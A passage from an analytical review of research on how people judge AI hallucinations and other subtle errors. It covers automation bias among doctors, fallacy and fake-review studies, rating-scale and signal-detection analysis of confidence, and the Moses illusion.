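Medical studies mostly test wrong advice without comparing small errors with large ones, but they do show how far professional knowledge protects a reader. In a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional help from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians who received sound recommendations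 scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Some of that loss may have come from lacking good advice rather than from following bad advice, because the comparison group received correct recommendations in all six cases and the trial had no group without AI. NEJM Clinician, a medical digest, describes the errors as clinically significant and adds that only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot at all. Trained doctors evidently failed to correct some serious errors, so there is little reason to expect that they would correct subtle ones.

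Experience made a clearer difference in a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned each image to a standard category of suspicion after seeing a category they believed an AI system had suggested. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, so these drops are probably larger than they would be with a system that made visible mistakes early on.

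The results differ when finding errors is the job. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues, who planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right in 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89% of the errors, and less senior doctors caught 80%. This suggests that attentive experts can catch small changes in wording, such as swapping left for right, which can send a surgeon to the wrong side of the body. But spelling mistakes are easier to find than invented facts, and the overall rates include both.

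Experts' advantage may also come partly from general scepticism. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how experienced tutors and novices judged tutoring decisions with AI help. The novices followed the AI more, which made them more accurate overall but led them to make more mistakes when it was wrong. The tutors sometimes rejected correct advice. A study that counts only the planted errors people catch would measure the benefit of the tutors' scepticism but miss the correct advice they rejected.

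Errors that arise naturally are a useful check on experiments that plant them. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a 2026 trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the answers from AMIE, a medical language model. They often described these as mild, for instance when the model assumed a patient's sex or mentioned a heart feature that the scan report did not state. The paper also reports that overseeing cardiologists identified hallucinations most of the time, which is encouraging evidence that specialists can notice subtle fabrications in real work. But the 6.5% is based on the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any hallucinations that none of them noticed.

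## Experiments that asked for confidence about other kinds of judgment

People accept small errors in many settings, but almost all the evidence that they feel less sure when they do so comes from the 2025 experiment. If people regularly feel doubt when they make this kind of mistake, they should also feel it when they judge arguments, product reviews or voices. One later study found something similar for certain kinds of bad argument, but in other studies people were often wrong and still fairly confident.

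### Logical fallacies

The closest parallel is *Label Over Logic?*, a study by some of the same researchers (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026). Participants judged the reasoning in comments on news stories. Some comments contained a logical fallacy, a flaw that can make a weak argument look convincing. People can often spot a fallacy by reading the argument carefully, without outside knowledge.

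In January 2026, 505 adults in the United States each judged 32 comments. Sixteen comments were sound and 16 contained fallacies, two from each of eight types. Participants rated the logical accuracy of each comment from 1 to 5, and their confidence in that rating on another five-point scale. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups were told that the comments came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, and the fifth saw no label. Regardless of label, all the comments came from one collection written with AI assistance.

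Participants rated hasty generalizations as more logical than several other fallacies but were less confident in those ratings, a pattern similar to the 2025 result for minor hallucinations. A hasty generalization draws a broad conclusion from too few cases, as when an advertiser claims that four out of five dentists recommend a toothpaste but only five dentists gave an opinion. Participants gave lower ratings, with more confidence, to slippery slopes, in which a small first step supposedly leads to disaster, and to appeals to the majority, which treat a belief as true because many people hold it. Nahar and colleagues note that hasty generalizations resemble minor hallucinations, and suggest that people may have sensed a problem while still judging the comment favourably.

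This evidence is exploratory. The study's research questions were about source labels, and the comparison with hallucinations appears in an appendix, where the researchers hedge it with "perhaps". They give no average ratings for each type, so "more logical" could mean that people accepted hasty generalizations or only that they rejected them less firmly. Fallacious comments averaged about 2.85 across the five groups, so people could rate one type as more logical than other fallacies and still place it near the middle of the scale. The material also seems to have included only six comments of each type, so one or two unusually persuasive comments could change how the types rank.

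One row in the table of confidence comparisons also conflicts with the text. It shows more confidence in judgments about hasty generalizations than in those about appeals to the majority. Two other rows show lower confidence for hasty generalizations than for appeals to tradition, and lower confidence for appeals to tradition than for appeals to the majority, so the three rows can't all be right. The conflicting row most likely has a reversed sign.

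The tables support the pattern more broadly than the researchers point out. They list selected significant differences between types, for logic ratings and for confidence, and 11 pairs of types appear in both lists. In ten of these pairs, all but the one in the doubtful row, people were less confident about the type they rated as more logical. Because the researchers printed only a selection, this count may overstate how regular the pattern is.

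### More acceptance without less confidence

The source labels are a stronger test because the researchers assigned them at random and the comments stayed the same. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Label on the comments | Logic rating, sound | Logic rating, fallacious | Confidence, sound | Confidence, fallacious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 3.87 | 2.40 | 3.93 | 3.82 |
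| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 3.92 | 3.87 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 3.95 | 3.90 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.89 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 3.78 | 3.79 |

People who saw no label were 0.11 points less confident about fallacious comments than about sound ones. That drop is less than a third of the drop from genuine answers to minor hallucinations in 2025. These participants also rated the fallacies much lower than the sound comments, so their slight doubt generally accompanied good judgments.

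A human label raised the average logic rating of fallacious comments from 2.40 to 3.35. This group's average confidence in those ratings was 3.79, practically the same as without a label and as the group's confidence about sound comments. It should have been lower if people felt doubt whenever they accepted a fallacy. The label "human with AI assistance" had much the same effect. The results for both logic and confidence held among the 415 participants who later identified their label correctly.

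The drop in confidence for fallacies seems to have been small in every group, and accepting more fallacies does not seem to have made it larger. Nahar and colleagues suggest that source labels inflate confidence, because the drop was statistically significant only in the group without a label. This is weak evidence, since three of the four labelled groups showed a smaller drop in the same direction and the drop did not differ significantly between groups.

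The results for labels and for fallacy types can both be right. Different types of fallacy give readers different arguments to examine, and some may cause hesitation even in readers who accept them. A human label adds no argument to examine, and it may have led people to examine the comments less, since the two groups with the most trusting ratings finished about three minutes sooner than the others.

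The researchers gave the same comments to the language models GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models reported average certainty of about 4.0 to 4.7, compared with 3.9 for people. Some of that certainty was justified, because on average the models also rated fallacies as less logical than people did. But they reported high certainty about appeals to nature and to tradition, the fallacies they rated as most logical, so their certainty was a poor guide to which flaws they had missed. People, by contrast, were less confident about the types of fallacy that were more persuasive.

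### Fake reviews and synthetic voices

People can feel fairly sure about whether a human or a machine produced something even when their judgments are no better than chance. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked 288 people in the United Kingdom to mark each of 50 product reviews as real or fake and say how confident they were. Half were real Amazon reviews, and ChatGPT o1 had written the other half, following instructions to vary the length and include the occasional typo.

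Participants judging whether reviews were real or fake were right 50.8% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. They called 66% of the real reviews real, but also called 64% of the fake ones real. Their average confidence was 67, apparently out of 100, and more confident participants were no more accurate than the others.

That last result is about differences between people, so it doesn't show whether each person was less confident about the reviews they got wrong. But people in this task had little basis for doubting their wrong answers more than their right ones. Someone who can't tell real reviews from fake ones at all is right only by luck, and has no way to know which answers to doubt.

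Confidence fell by about three points over the 50 reviews, although participants received no feedback and their accuracy rose slightly. Meng and colleagues suggest that people grew more uncertain as they encountered more hard cases. This doubt is about the task as a whole, so it would not help identify which reviews a person had misjudged.

A small study of voices found a similar mixture. For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) had 22 people listen to 16 short recordings of scam phone calls. Human speakers recorded eight, and a speech program produced the other eight from the same scripts. Listeners labeled each one "AI", "human" or "uncertain", then rated their confidence on a four-step scale from "not confident at all" to "very confident".

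Only 37.5% of the answers were correct. The researchers describe this as worse than chance, but they counted every "uncertain" answer as wrong and compared the result with the 50% expected from guessing between two options. A separate measure of how well listeners distinguished the two kinds of voice was near zero. Both results would be expected if listeners answered "uncertain" about a quarter of the time and otherwise guessed. Listeners may therefore have expressed some of their doubt by answering "uncertain" rather than by giving lower confidence ratings.

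For each of the 16 recordings, the most common confidence rating was still "somewhat" or "very" confident. In one case, 73% of listeners mistook a synthetic voice for a human one, and the most common rating was "very confident". Bhatti and colleagues asked afterwards whether confidence had changed during the task, and 12 of the 22 participants said theirs had fallen. The sample is too small for the exact figures to be reliable, but listeners' poor judgment and fairly high confidence match the results of the review study.

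These tasks may give people fewer reasons for doubt than fact-checking does. A false statement about the Sun can contradict something the reader knows, and the reader can look up the right answer, but a fake review of a saucepan may contain nothing the reader could recognize as false. Readers have to judge by style, and listeners by signs such as pauses and "um", which the researchers had written into the scripts for both kinds of voice. People may be confident because they notice such signs, without knowing that the signs are no longer informative.

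Neither study compared subtle fakes with crude ones, so neither could have detected the dip in confidence that Nahar and colleagues found in 2025. But both studies show that people can be wrong very often and still keep most of their confidence.

### Confidence after a model's factual answer

An experiment on factual questions is closer to the case of hallucinations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people in the United States eight two-choice questions. For each question, participants read a reply from a fictional model called Theta, then gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7. Half of Theta's replies were wrong. The researchers also varied whether a reply included an explanation and whether it included links to sources.

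| What the reply contained | Confidence when the model was right | Confidence when the model was wrong | People's correct answers when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 4.55 | 4.92 | 22% |
| Answer and explanation | 5.26 | 5.47 | 17% |
| Answer and sources | 5.50 | 5.43 | 32% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 5.83 | 5.61 | 23% |

After seeing only the model's answer, people were more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. Kim and colleagues warn that this probably reflects their choice of questions and not a general rule. They wanted questions that most people could not answer unaided, so they kept only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. One asked whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. (They don't, because echidnas also lay eggs.) The wrong answer to such questions often sounds more plausible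 than the right one.

The averages combine people who accepted the wrong answer with people who rejected it, but they still limit how doubtful the first group could have been. When the wrong answer came with an explanation, 83% of people accepted it, and the overall average confidence was 5.47. Even if everyone who rejected it had reported the maximum confidence of 7, those who accepted it would need to have averaged at least 5.15. That is more than a point above the middle of the scale, so the people who accepted these wrong answers were, on average, fairly confident in their judgment.

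Explanations raised confidence whether the answer was right or wrong. Sources also raised confidence in both cases, but slightly more when the answer was right, and they helped people reject wrong answers. This is some evidence that good sources bring confidence closer to accuracy.

Most of that reassurance can't have come from reading the sources. People opened a link in about a quarter of the cases where links were provided, and 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When the model was wrong, those who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, so they were better than the links a chatbot user might get. In the 2025 experiment, people who ran their own searches did not become significantly more confident about minor hallucinations, perhaps because they had to deal with the results instead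 of just seeing that sources existed.

Three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half. People agreed with the model 70% of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction and 83% of the time when it was consistent, but Kim and colleagues list no significant difference in confidence. The contradictions seem to have changed some people's answers without making the whole group noticeably less sure, though three questions are limited evidence for a general claim.

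*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* also describes a preliminary study in which 16 people talked through their reasoning while using ChatGPT. Some said they had lost confidence because a link was broken, a source looked disreputable or the chatbot changed its answer. Their confidence rose when the chatbot showed sources, repeated itself or gave more information. Their confidence therefore depended partly on repetition and extra text, which are weak evidence that an answer is true.

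Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had participants read a model's answers to exam or trivia questions and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers call this estimate "human confidence", but it is a judgment about the answer, so it corresponds to perceived accuracy rather than to people's confidence in their own rating. It can still show whether readers are more doubtful when an answer is wrong.

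People's estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but only slightly. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. Given one right answer and one wrong answer at random, their estimates would favour the right one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own probabilities for their answers would favour it 75% to 78% of the time. Those probabilities thus contained useful information about the models' mistakes that the explanations did not convey to readers.

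In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People gave much lower estimates to answers that began with "I am not sure" than to answers that began with "I am sure". They gave higher estimates when explanations were longer, but the extra length did not make them any better at telling right answers from wrong. Readers evidently responded to an open admission of uncertainty, which the minor hallucinations in the 2025 experiment lacked.

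Doubt also helped little when people didn't know enough to act on it. In the exam part of the study, participants chose their own answer after reading the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on those questions.

### When doubt appears

Some of the contrast between doubtful raters in 2025 and overconfident raters elsewhere comes from differences in what the researchers compared. Average confidence in ratings of minor hallucinations was 3.53, or 63% of the way up the scale. Confidence was similar in the fake-review study, where it averaged 67 out of 100, and among people shown a bare wrong answer, who reported 4.92 out of 7, or 65% of the way up.

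Scales with different wording don't convert exactly, but these figures give no sign that people were unusually hesitant about minor hallucinations. In 2025, Nahar and colleagues could compare confidence in minor hallucinations with confidence in genuine answers and major hallucinations, and it looked low. Confidence looked high in the study by Meng and colleagues, who compared it with the share of correct answers. If Meng's team had mixed some obvious fakes into their 50 reviews, they might also have found lower confidence for the convincing ones.

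Difficulty alone does not seem enough to make people doubtful, since participants who judged reviews and voices stayed fairly confident in a nearly impossible task. People were more reliably doubtful when they had a visible reason to hesitate, such as a broken link, a changed answer or the words "I am not sure". Hasty generalizations may also give them a reason, because a careful reader can notice that the evidence is thin without being able to say that the conclusion is false. People had less reason to hesitate when a wrong answer fitted what they already believed, or when they saw a reassuring label or explanation.

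This suggests that confidence should vary among minor hallucinations. Few people have heard that the Sun is pale violet, so even those who accept it may hesitate. The false answer that Napoleon was 5 feet 4 fits a popular belief, so it should cause less doubt. The average of 3.53 could then combine errors that people accept hesitantly with errors that they accept as confidently as the truth, and confidence ratings would help to find only the former.

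## What the accuracy and confidence scales measure

Part of the pattern could come from how people use rating scales rather than from doubt about small errors. A rater who gives a mostly true answer a 4 may have missed the fabrication, or may have noticed it and still thought 4 was fair. Confidence ratings are also ambiguous, because people often report less confidence when they choose a rating near the middle of a scale.

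### Two readings of "somewhat accurate"

A rater can use an accuracy scale to report how much of an answer is true, so that a 4 means "most of this is right" (the share reading). They can also use it to report how strongly they believe the answer, so that a 4 means "I lean towards thinking this is true" (the likelihood reading).

One question in the 2025 experiment was what happens if you swallow gum. An answer might correctly explain that gum passes through the body but wrongly add that this takes two weeks. A doctor might spot the error and still give the answer a 4 because the rest is right. Someone who knows nothing about digestion might also give it a 4 because it sounds plausible. A researcher who treats every 4 for a false answer as a failure would count both people, even though only the second was fooled.

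The scale's wording doesn't show whether people rated how much of an answer was true or how likely it was to be true. Nahar and colleagues report labels only for the two ends of the scale, and both contain the word "completely", which fits a rating of how much was true. In the 2024 experiment, the midpoint was "Unsure", which fits a rating of likelihood and leaves no obvious place for an answer that the rater knows is half true.

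The ratings of genuine answers suggest that raters weren't simply scoring the share of each answer that was true. These answers contained no known errors, so anyone who believed them and rated them that way should have chosen 5. The average rating without search results was 3.98. Some raters must have suspected errors that weren't there, or avoided a 5 because they weren't sure.

The share reading explains the high accuracy ratings for minor hallucinations, and it can also explain some of the low confidence. The doctor in the example knows the facts but may wonder whether one false detail deserves a 4, a 3 or a 2. Since the confidence question was about the accuracy rating, this hesitation would lower the doctor's confidence rating. Wholly true or wholly false answers don't raise the same difficulty, so confidence could be lower for minor hallucinations even among people who spotted every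 fabrication.

Researchers could separate the two readings by asking "Does this answer contain any false statement?" and then "How much of the answer is true?" The first question would show whether a rater noticed something wrong, and the second how much of the answer they still believed. Asking raters to mark the words they think are false would show whether they had found the planted error or suspected a true detail.

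Some researchers already divide perceived accuracy into parts. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) had 193 people rate language models on five aspects of reliability. On a scale from −1 to +1, the models averaged 0.34 for factual accuracy but only 0.09 for presenting information without deception, so people do distinguish between these aspects when asked about each separately. The questionnaire pairs positive and negative statements to check that people answer consistently. For minor hallucinations, these statements would need careful wording, because a reader can consistently agree both that an answer is mostly true and that it contains a falsehood.

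### Evidence, cut-offs and confidence

Signal detection theory is a standard account of how people make decisions from imperfect evidence. Applied to accuracy ratings, it has four steps:

1. Each answer leaves the reader with an overall impression, which we can picture as a point on a line running from "seems false" to "seems true".
2. Impressions vary between readers and between answers, so each kind of answer produces a bell curve of points. Genuine answers lie further towards "seems true" on average, but the curves overlap.
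3. The reader sets a cut-off on the line and calls an answer accurate if the impression falls above it.
4. The reader's confidence grows with the distance between the impression and the cut-off.

The distance between the centres of two curves, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well people can tell two kinds of answer apart, wherever they put the cut-off. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives an example with memory for faces. One person correctly recognizes 84% of the faces they have seen and mistakes 16% of new faces for ones they have seen. Another person has rates of 98% and 50%. The first person gets 84% of all the faces right and the second only 74%, because the second is more willing to say that a face is familiar, but both have a d′ of about 2.

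The formula is d′ = z(share of genuine answers accepted) − z(share of false answers accepted), where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. In the 2024 experiment, people who saw no warning put 72% of genuine answers, 50% of minor hallucinations and 27% of major ones on the accurate side of the scale. So d′ was about 0.6 between genuine answers and minor hallucinations, and 1.2 between genuine answers and major ones. These values are rough because they combine all readers and questions and assume the curves are equally wide. They suggest that major hallucinations were about twice as far from genuine answers as minor ones.

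If confidence grows with distance from the cut-off, people should be least confident about borderline cases. In *Exploratory Movement Generates Higher-Order Information That Is Sufficient for Accurate Perception*, people judged whether a target was within reach and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were least confident about targets near the limit of their reach and more confident about those clearly near or far.

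Readers' doubt about an answer should depend on how close it is to their cut-off for accuracy, so the fact that minor hallucinations lie between genuine answers and major hallucinations may not explain why they cause doubt. Without search results, major hallucinations in the 2025 study had an average accuracy rating of 3.01, almost exactly the middle of the scale, while minor ones averaged 3.66. If the middle of the scale marks the cut-off, people should have been least confident about the major hallucinations, but puzzlingly they were less confident about the minor ones.

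### How the spread of ratings could solve the puzzle

An average accuracy rating of 3 can come from ten people who all chose 3, or from five who chose 1 and five who chose 5. The first group would probably be unsure of their ratings and the second quite sure, because confidence tends to rise towards the ends of a scale.

*Rating our certainty* (Double, Pinkus and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2015 experiment by Lebreton and colleagues in which people rated how pleasant paintings were. They were more confident when they found a painting very pleasant or very unpleasant. Double and colleagues found the same U-shaped pattern in three experiments of their own, each with about 100 people. Participants said how much they liked paintings, how far they agreed with general statements about society, or when paintings had been made, and rated their confidence. The dating task is the closest to judging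 a factual answer, because each painting has a correct date.

The table gives an invented example of accuracy ratings. In it, ten people rate each kind of answer, and each person's confidence depends only on the rating they choose.

| Accuracy rating | Confidence with that rating | People choosing it, minor hallucination | People choosing it, major hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 0 | 3 |
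| 2 | 3.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average accuracy** | | **3.7** | **3.0** |
| **Average confidence** | | **3.50** | **3.82** |

These averages resemble the real ones, even though nobody in the example has any special feeling about small errors. Most people give the minor hallucination a cautious 4. Some find the major hallucination absurd and others believe it, but both groups are fairly sure. In signal detection theory, the curve for major hallucinations is wide, so more of it lies far from the cut-off.

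The published figures allow a rough check on this explanation. Some researchers estimate confidence from the squared distance between a rating and the neutral point, as in *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, although the paper notes that these estimates don't always match the confidence people report. For a set of accuracy ratings, the average squared distance from the midpoint, 3, is the variance plus (mean − 3)².

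The standard deviations that Nahar and colleagues report are apparently for each person's average over three answers. Single ratings vary more than such averages. If the reported standard deviation is *s* and the correlation between a person's ratings is *r*, the variance of single ratings is 3*s*² / (1 + 2*r*). The last column of the next table assumes that *r* is between 0 and 0.2 and that confidence is 1.4 points higher at the ends of the scale than in the middle, as in the invented example.

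| Group | *s*, minor | *s*, major | Actual confidence gap (major − minor) | Gap expected from spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.07 to 0.17 |
| Fixed search results | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.16 to 0.22 |
| Own searches | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.17 | 0.41 to 0.58 |

In all three groups, ratings of major hallucinations were more spread out than ratings of minor ones, so the expected confidence gap is in the right direction. But under this explanation, the gap should be by far the largest among people who ran their own searches, and it wasn't. Assuming a weaker link between extreme ratings and confidence would lower the expected gap for that group to the actual 0.17, but the spread of ratings would then explain very little of the gap without search results. The spread therefore plausibly explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The calculation uses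 invented values for the link, so we would need the individual ratings to know how much the spread explains.

The most useful comparison in those data would be between people who gave the same accuracy rating to different kinds of answer. If spread explains the whole pattern, people who rated a minor hallucination 4 should be about as confident as people who rated a major one 4. If small errors cause a doubt of their own, people who rated the minor hallucination should be less confident. Comparing minor hallucinations with genuine answers would be less decisive. Impressions of genuine answers lie further above the cut-off, so people should be slightly more confident when they rate those answers 4, even if spread explains the whole pattern.

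The data would also show whether people were divided over major hallucinations. If most of them confidently chose 3, the explanation would fail. They might instead have used the share reading and felt sure that the answer was half true. *The Sense of Confidence during Probabilistic Learning* shows why a middling rating need not mean doubt. All the participants in that experiment tended to be more confident in probability estimates further from 50%. But the link was only partial, because someone who has seen a coin land heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses can be very sure that the probability is about 50%.

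Asking people how confident they are in a rating can change the rating. Double and colleagues compared people who were asked about their confidence with people who were not, and found that the question made ratings of liking and agreement more extreme but estimates of dates less extreme. The confidence question might therefore have moved accuracy ratings towards the middle in the 2025 experiment. This can't easily explain why people rated minor hallucinations higher than in 2024, when there was no confidence question, because those ratings moved away from the middle.

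### Differences between averages

Average accuracy ratings are also a poor measure of how well people tell true answers from false ones. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) illustrates this with an example from essay marking. When Higham moved from Canada, where the average mark was about 70%, to the United Kingdom, where it was about 62%, he had to lower his marks even though his opinion of the essays hadn't changed.

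How raters use the scale can affect the difference between two averages as well as the averages themselves. Higham and colleagues modelled people rating true and false news from 1 to 7, keeping their ability to tell the two apart constant (d′ = 1). True news scored 0.997 points higher than false news when the simulated raters used the whole scale, and 2.180 points higher when they mostly chose 1 or 7.

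Higham and colleagues also reanalyzed data from people who had played *Bad News*, a game designed to teach them to recognize misinformation, and found that the players had become stricter but not more discerning. After the game, the players rated both true and false posts as less reliable. Ratings of false posts fell further, which suggested better discernment, but this improvement disappeared with a measure that depends much less on how people use the scale.

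They recommend the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. A value of 50% means that people can't tell them apart. Based on the shares of "inaccurate", "Unsure" and "accurate" ratings from unwarned participants in 2024, the area is about 62% for genuine answers against minor hallucinations and 75% against major ones, so minor hallucinations were harder to tell from the truth by this measure too.

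This criticism does little to weaken the finding that people rate minor hallucinations as more accurate than major ones. Different raters may have used the scale differently, but that would not produce this order, because the same people rated both kinds on the same scale. In 2024, the order also held at both places where one could divide the scale, as people rejected minor hallucinations less often and accepted them more often.

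Comparisons between the search groups in 2025 are less reliable. Genuine answers scored 0.32 points higher than minor hallucinations when people had no search results, and 0.74 points higher when they ran their own searches. The most natural explanation is that people who searched were better at telling the two apart, but they were also more confident and may have used the ends of the scale more freely. How much of the larger gap came from this difference in scale use can't be determined from the averages alone.

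### Whether people know which ratings are wrong

The average confidence of 3.53 for minor hallucinations doesn't show whether the people who accepted them were less confident than those who rejected them. Suppose seven raters in ten accept a minor hallucination and three reject it. The overall average is 3.53 if those who accept it average 3.35 and those who reject it average 3.95, but it is also 3.53 if the two groups average 3.65 and 3.25. Low confidence would help identify the mistaken raters in the first case, but in the second, the raters who were right would be less confident on average.

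Signal detection theory gives a reason to expect the second case. When an answer fools most readers, their impressions of it fall on the "accurate" side of the cut-off, many of them well beyond it. The few readers who reject the answer have impressions just on the other side, so they should be less sure. The invented example shows the same pattern. The seven people who accept the minor hallucination have an average confidence of 3.69, and the one who rejects it has 3.6. For the major hallucination, those who reject it are more confident than those who accept it (4.05 against 3.84).

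Low confidence could therefore show that an answer is hard to judge without showing who has judged it wrongly. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* makes a related distinction between metacognitive ability, which is how well people can tell how good their own judgments are, and bias, which is a tendency to use the upper or lower part of the confidence scale. It treats average confidence as a measure of bias and argues that a measure of metacognitive ability should not depend on this bias.

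Studies of news give mixed evidence on whether people are less confident when they are wrong. *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news* found that people's confidence did not reliably predict whether they were right. The researchers had chosen news items on which people would do no better than chance on average, and they suggest that confidence may become less informative when the false part of a story is peripheral. Many minor hallucinations are peripheral in this way. *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate* reports that people judged a headline better when they were more confident about it. But people who were more confident in general were worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

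To settle the question for hallucinations, researchers would need to analyze each rating together with its confidence rating. *Measuring metacognitive performance* explains one measure of resolution, the area under the type 2 ROC curve. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen correct judgment received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, again counting ties as half. A general preference for high or low confidence ratings doesn't affect it.

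Resolution is limited by how well people can tell true answers from false ones, which is measured by d′. Psychologists allow for this with a measure called meta-d′, which *Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) recommends for AI models too. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce people's actual confidence ratings if they used all the available information when rating confidence. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ shows how efficiently they used that information. If d′ were 0.6 and meta-d′ were 0.3, their confidence would reflect half the information behind their judgments.

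People can be quite efficient in this sense when they judge facts. *Navigating the COVID-19 infodemic* reports an efficiency of 82% for knowledge about COVID-19 in Great Britain, and cites an earlier German study that found 47% for climate change. For general science, neither study found a significant difference from 100%. Efficiency may be lower on subjects with a lot of misinformation, which is a concern for experiments based on popular misconceptions. But even perfect efficiency would normally leave people with poor resolution for minor hallucinations, because a d′ of about 0.6 means they have little information to judge from.

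An analysis of whether people are less confident when their ratings are wrong should include only genuine answers and minor hallucinations. If it included major hallucinations, people might seem to recognize their mistakes merely because they were confident about rejecting obvious falsehoods. Researchers should also compare people who judged the same answer, since otherwise differences in confidence might only reflect how hard the answers were to judge.

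All these measures require a clear standard of right and wrong, which the accuracy scale doesn't provide. If the doctor in the gum example rates the answer a 4 and is very confident, the analysis would count that as a confident mistake, even though the doctor understood the answer perfectly. In a better experiment, people would judge whether the answer contains a false statement, then rate their confidence in that "yes" or "no".

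## Psychological explanations for accepting small errors with doubt

People who accept a false answer have usually noticed nothing wrong with it, so they have no obvious reason to feel unsure. An explanation of how people rate minor hallucinations therefore has to account for both fairly high accuracy ratings and lower confidence than people have when rating cruder falsehoods. Nahar and colleagues did not test any explanation in their 2025 study, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on how people read, remember and decide.

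### Partial matching

When asked how many of each animal Moses took on the ark, most people say two, even though they know the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson demonstrated this "Moses illusion" in 1981. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020), participants gave such answers 52.3% of the time, even though they knew the relevant facts and had been told that some questions might be unanswerable. Erickson and Mattson also found that people missed the error when the question named other biblical figures, but not when it named Nixon.

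The usual explanation is partial matching. Readers compare a statement with what they remember and accept it when enough of it fits, without checking every word. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" because Moses is similar enough to Noah that they miss the error. Similarly, a reader might accept an answer that gets Napoleon's height wrong by 2.5 inches but reject one that makes him 7 feet 2.

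Reder and Kusbit arrived at this explanation in 1991 by ruling out others, as Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) recount in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*. If people noticed the wrong name and politely ignored it, they should find it easier to report such errors than to overlook them, but they found it harder. They also spent, if anything, longer reading the names they failed to question, so they had not skipped them. Trouble recalling the facts did not explain the missed errors either, because participants who studied the true statements beforehand answered faster and knew more answers but caught no more errors.

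Drawing attention to the wrong word helps only a little. When Kamas and colleagues printed it in capitals, the share of errors people missed fell from 34% to 25%. Part of that improvement was general suspicion, because participants also rejected more sound questions when a word was in capitals. Expertise also helps only partly. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, gave graduate students in biology and history questions such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (They were searching for gold.) The students missed fewer errors in their own field but still missed some, even when the errors were in bold and underlined.

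Partial matching explains high accuracy ratings well, but its simplest form predicts no doubt, since a reader who mistakes Moses for Noah should be as sure of the answer "two" as a reader who saw the right name. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) tested this in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*. In their first experiment, 100 people answered 20 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a wrong name or detail. They had five seconds to give a first answer while remembering a pattern of crosses, and then answered again with no time limit. The table shows their confidence in their first answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

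| Question | First answer | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 90.3 |
| Sound | Wrong | 39.7 |
| Contains an error | Right (spotted the error) | 93.7 |
| Contains an error | Wrong (mostly missed the error) | 72.1 |

People who gave wrong answers to the distorted questions were about 18 points less confident than people who correctly answered undistorted ones, although they'd had almost no time to reflect. They seem to have sensed that something was wrong without knowing what. *The Moses illusion* describes a later version of partial matching that could explain this, in which a reader first flags a possible mismatch, then inspects the wording and may confirm the error. Someone who flags a mismatch but never confirms it could accept the answer and still feel uneasy.

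However, this doubt was large among people who later corrected themselves and small among those who were still wrong after taking their time. When Beucler and colleagues left out "don't know" answers, the drop in confidence among people who stayed wrong was no longer statistically significant. Raters who accept a minor hallucination probably most resemble the people who stayed wrong, because the rating they submit is their final answer.

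Confidence also depended on how convincing the wrong word was. The more people a question fooled, the more confident they were in their wrong answers, and the less confident others were when they spotted the error. People therefore had the least doubt about the errors they were most likely to miss, as signal detection theory would also predict.

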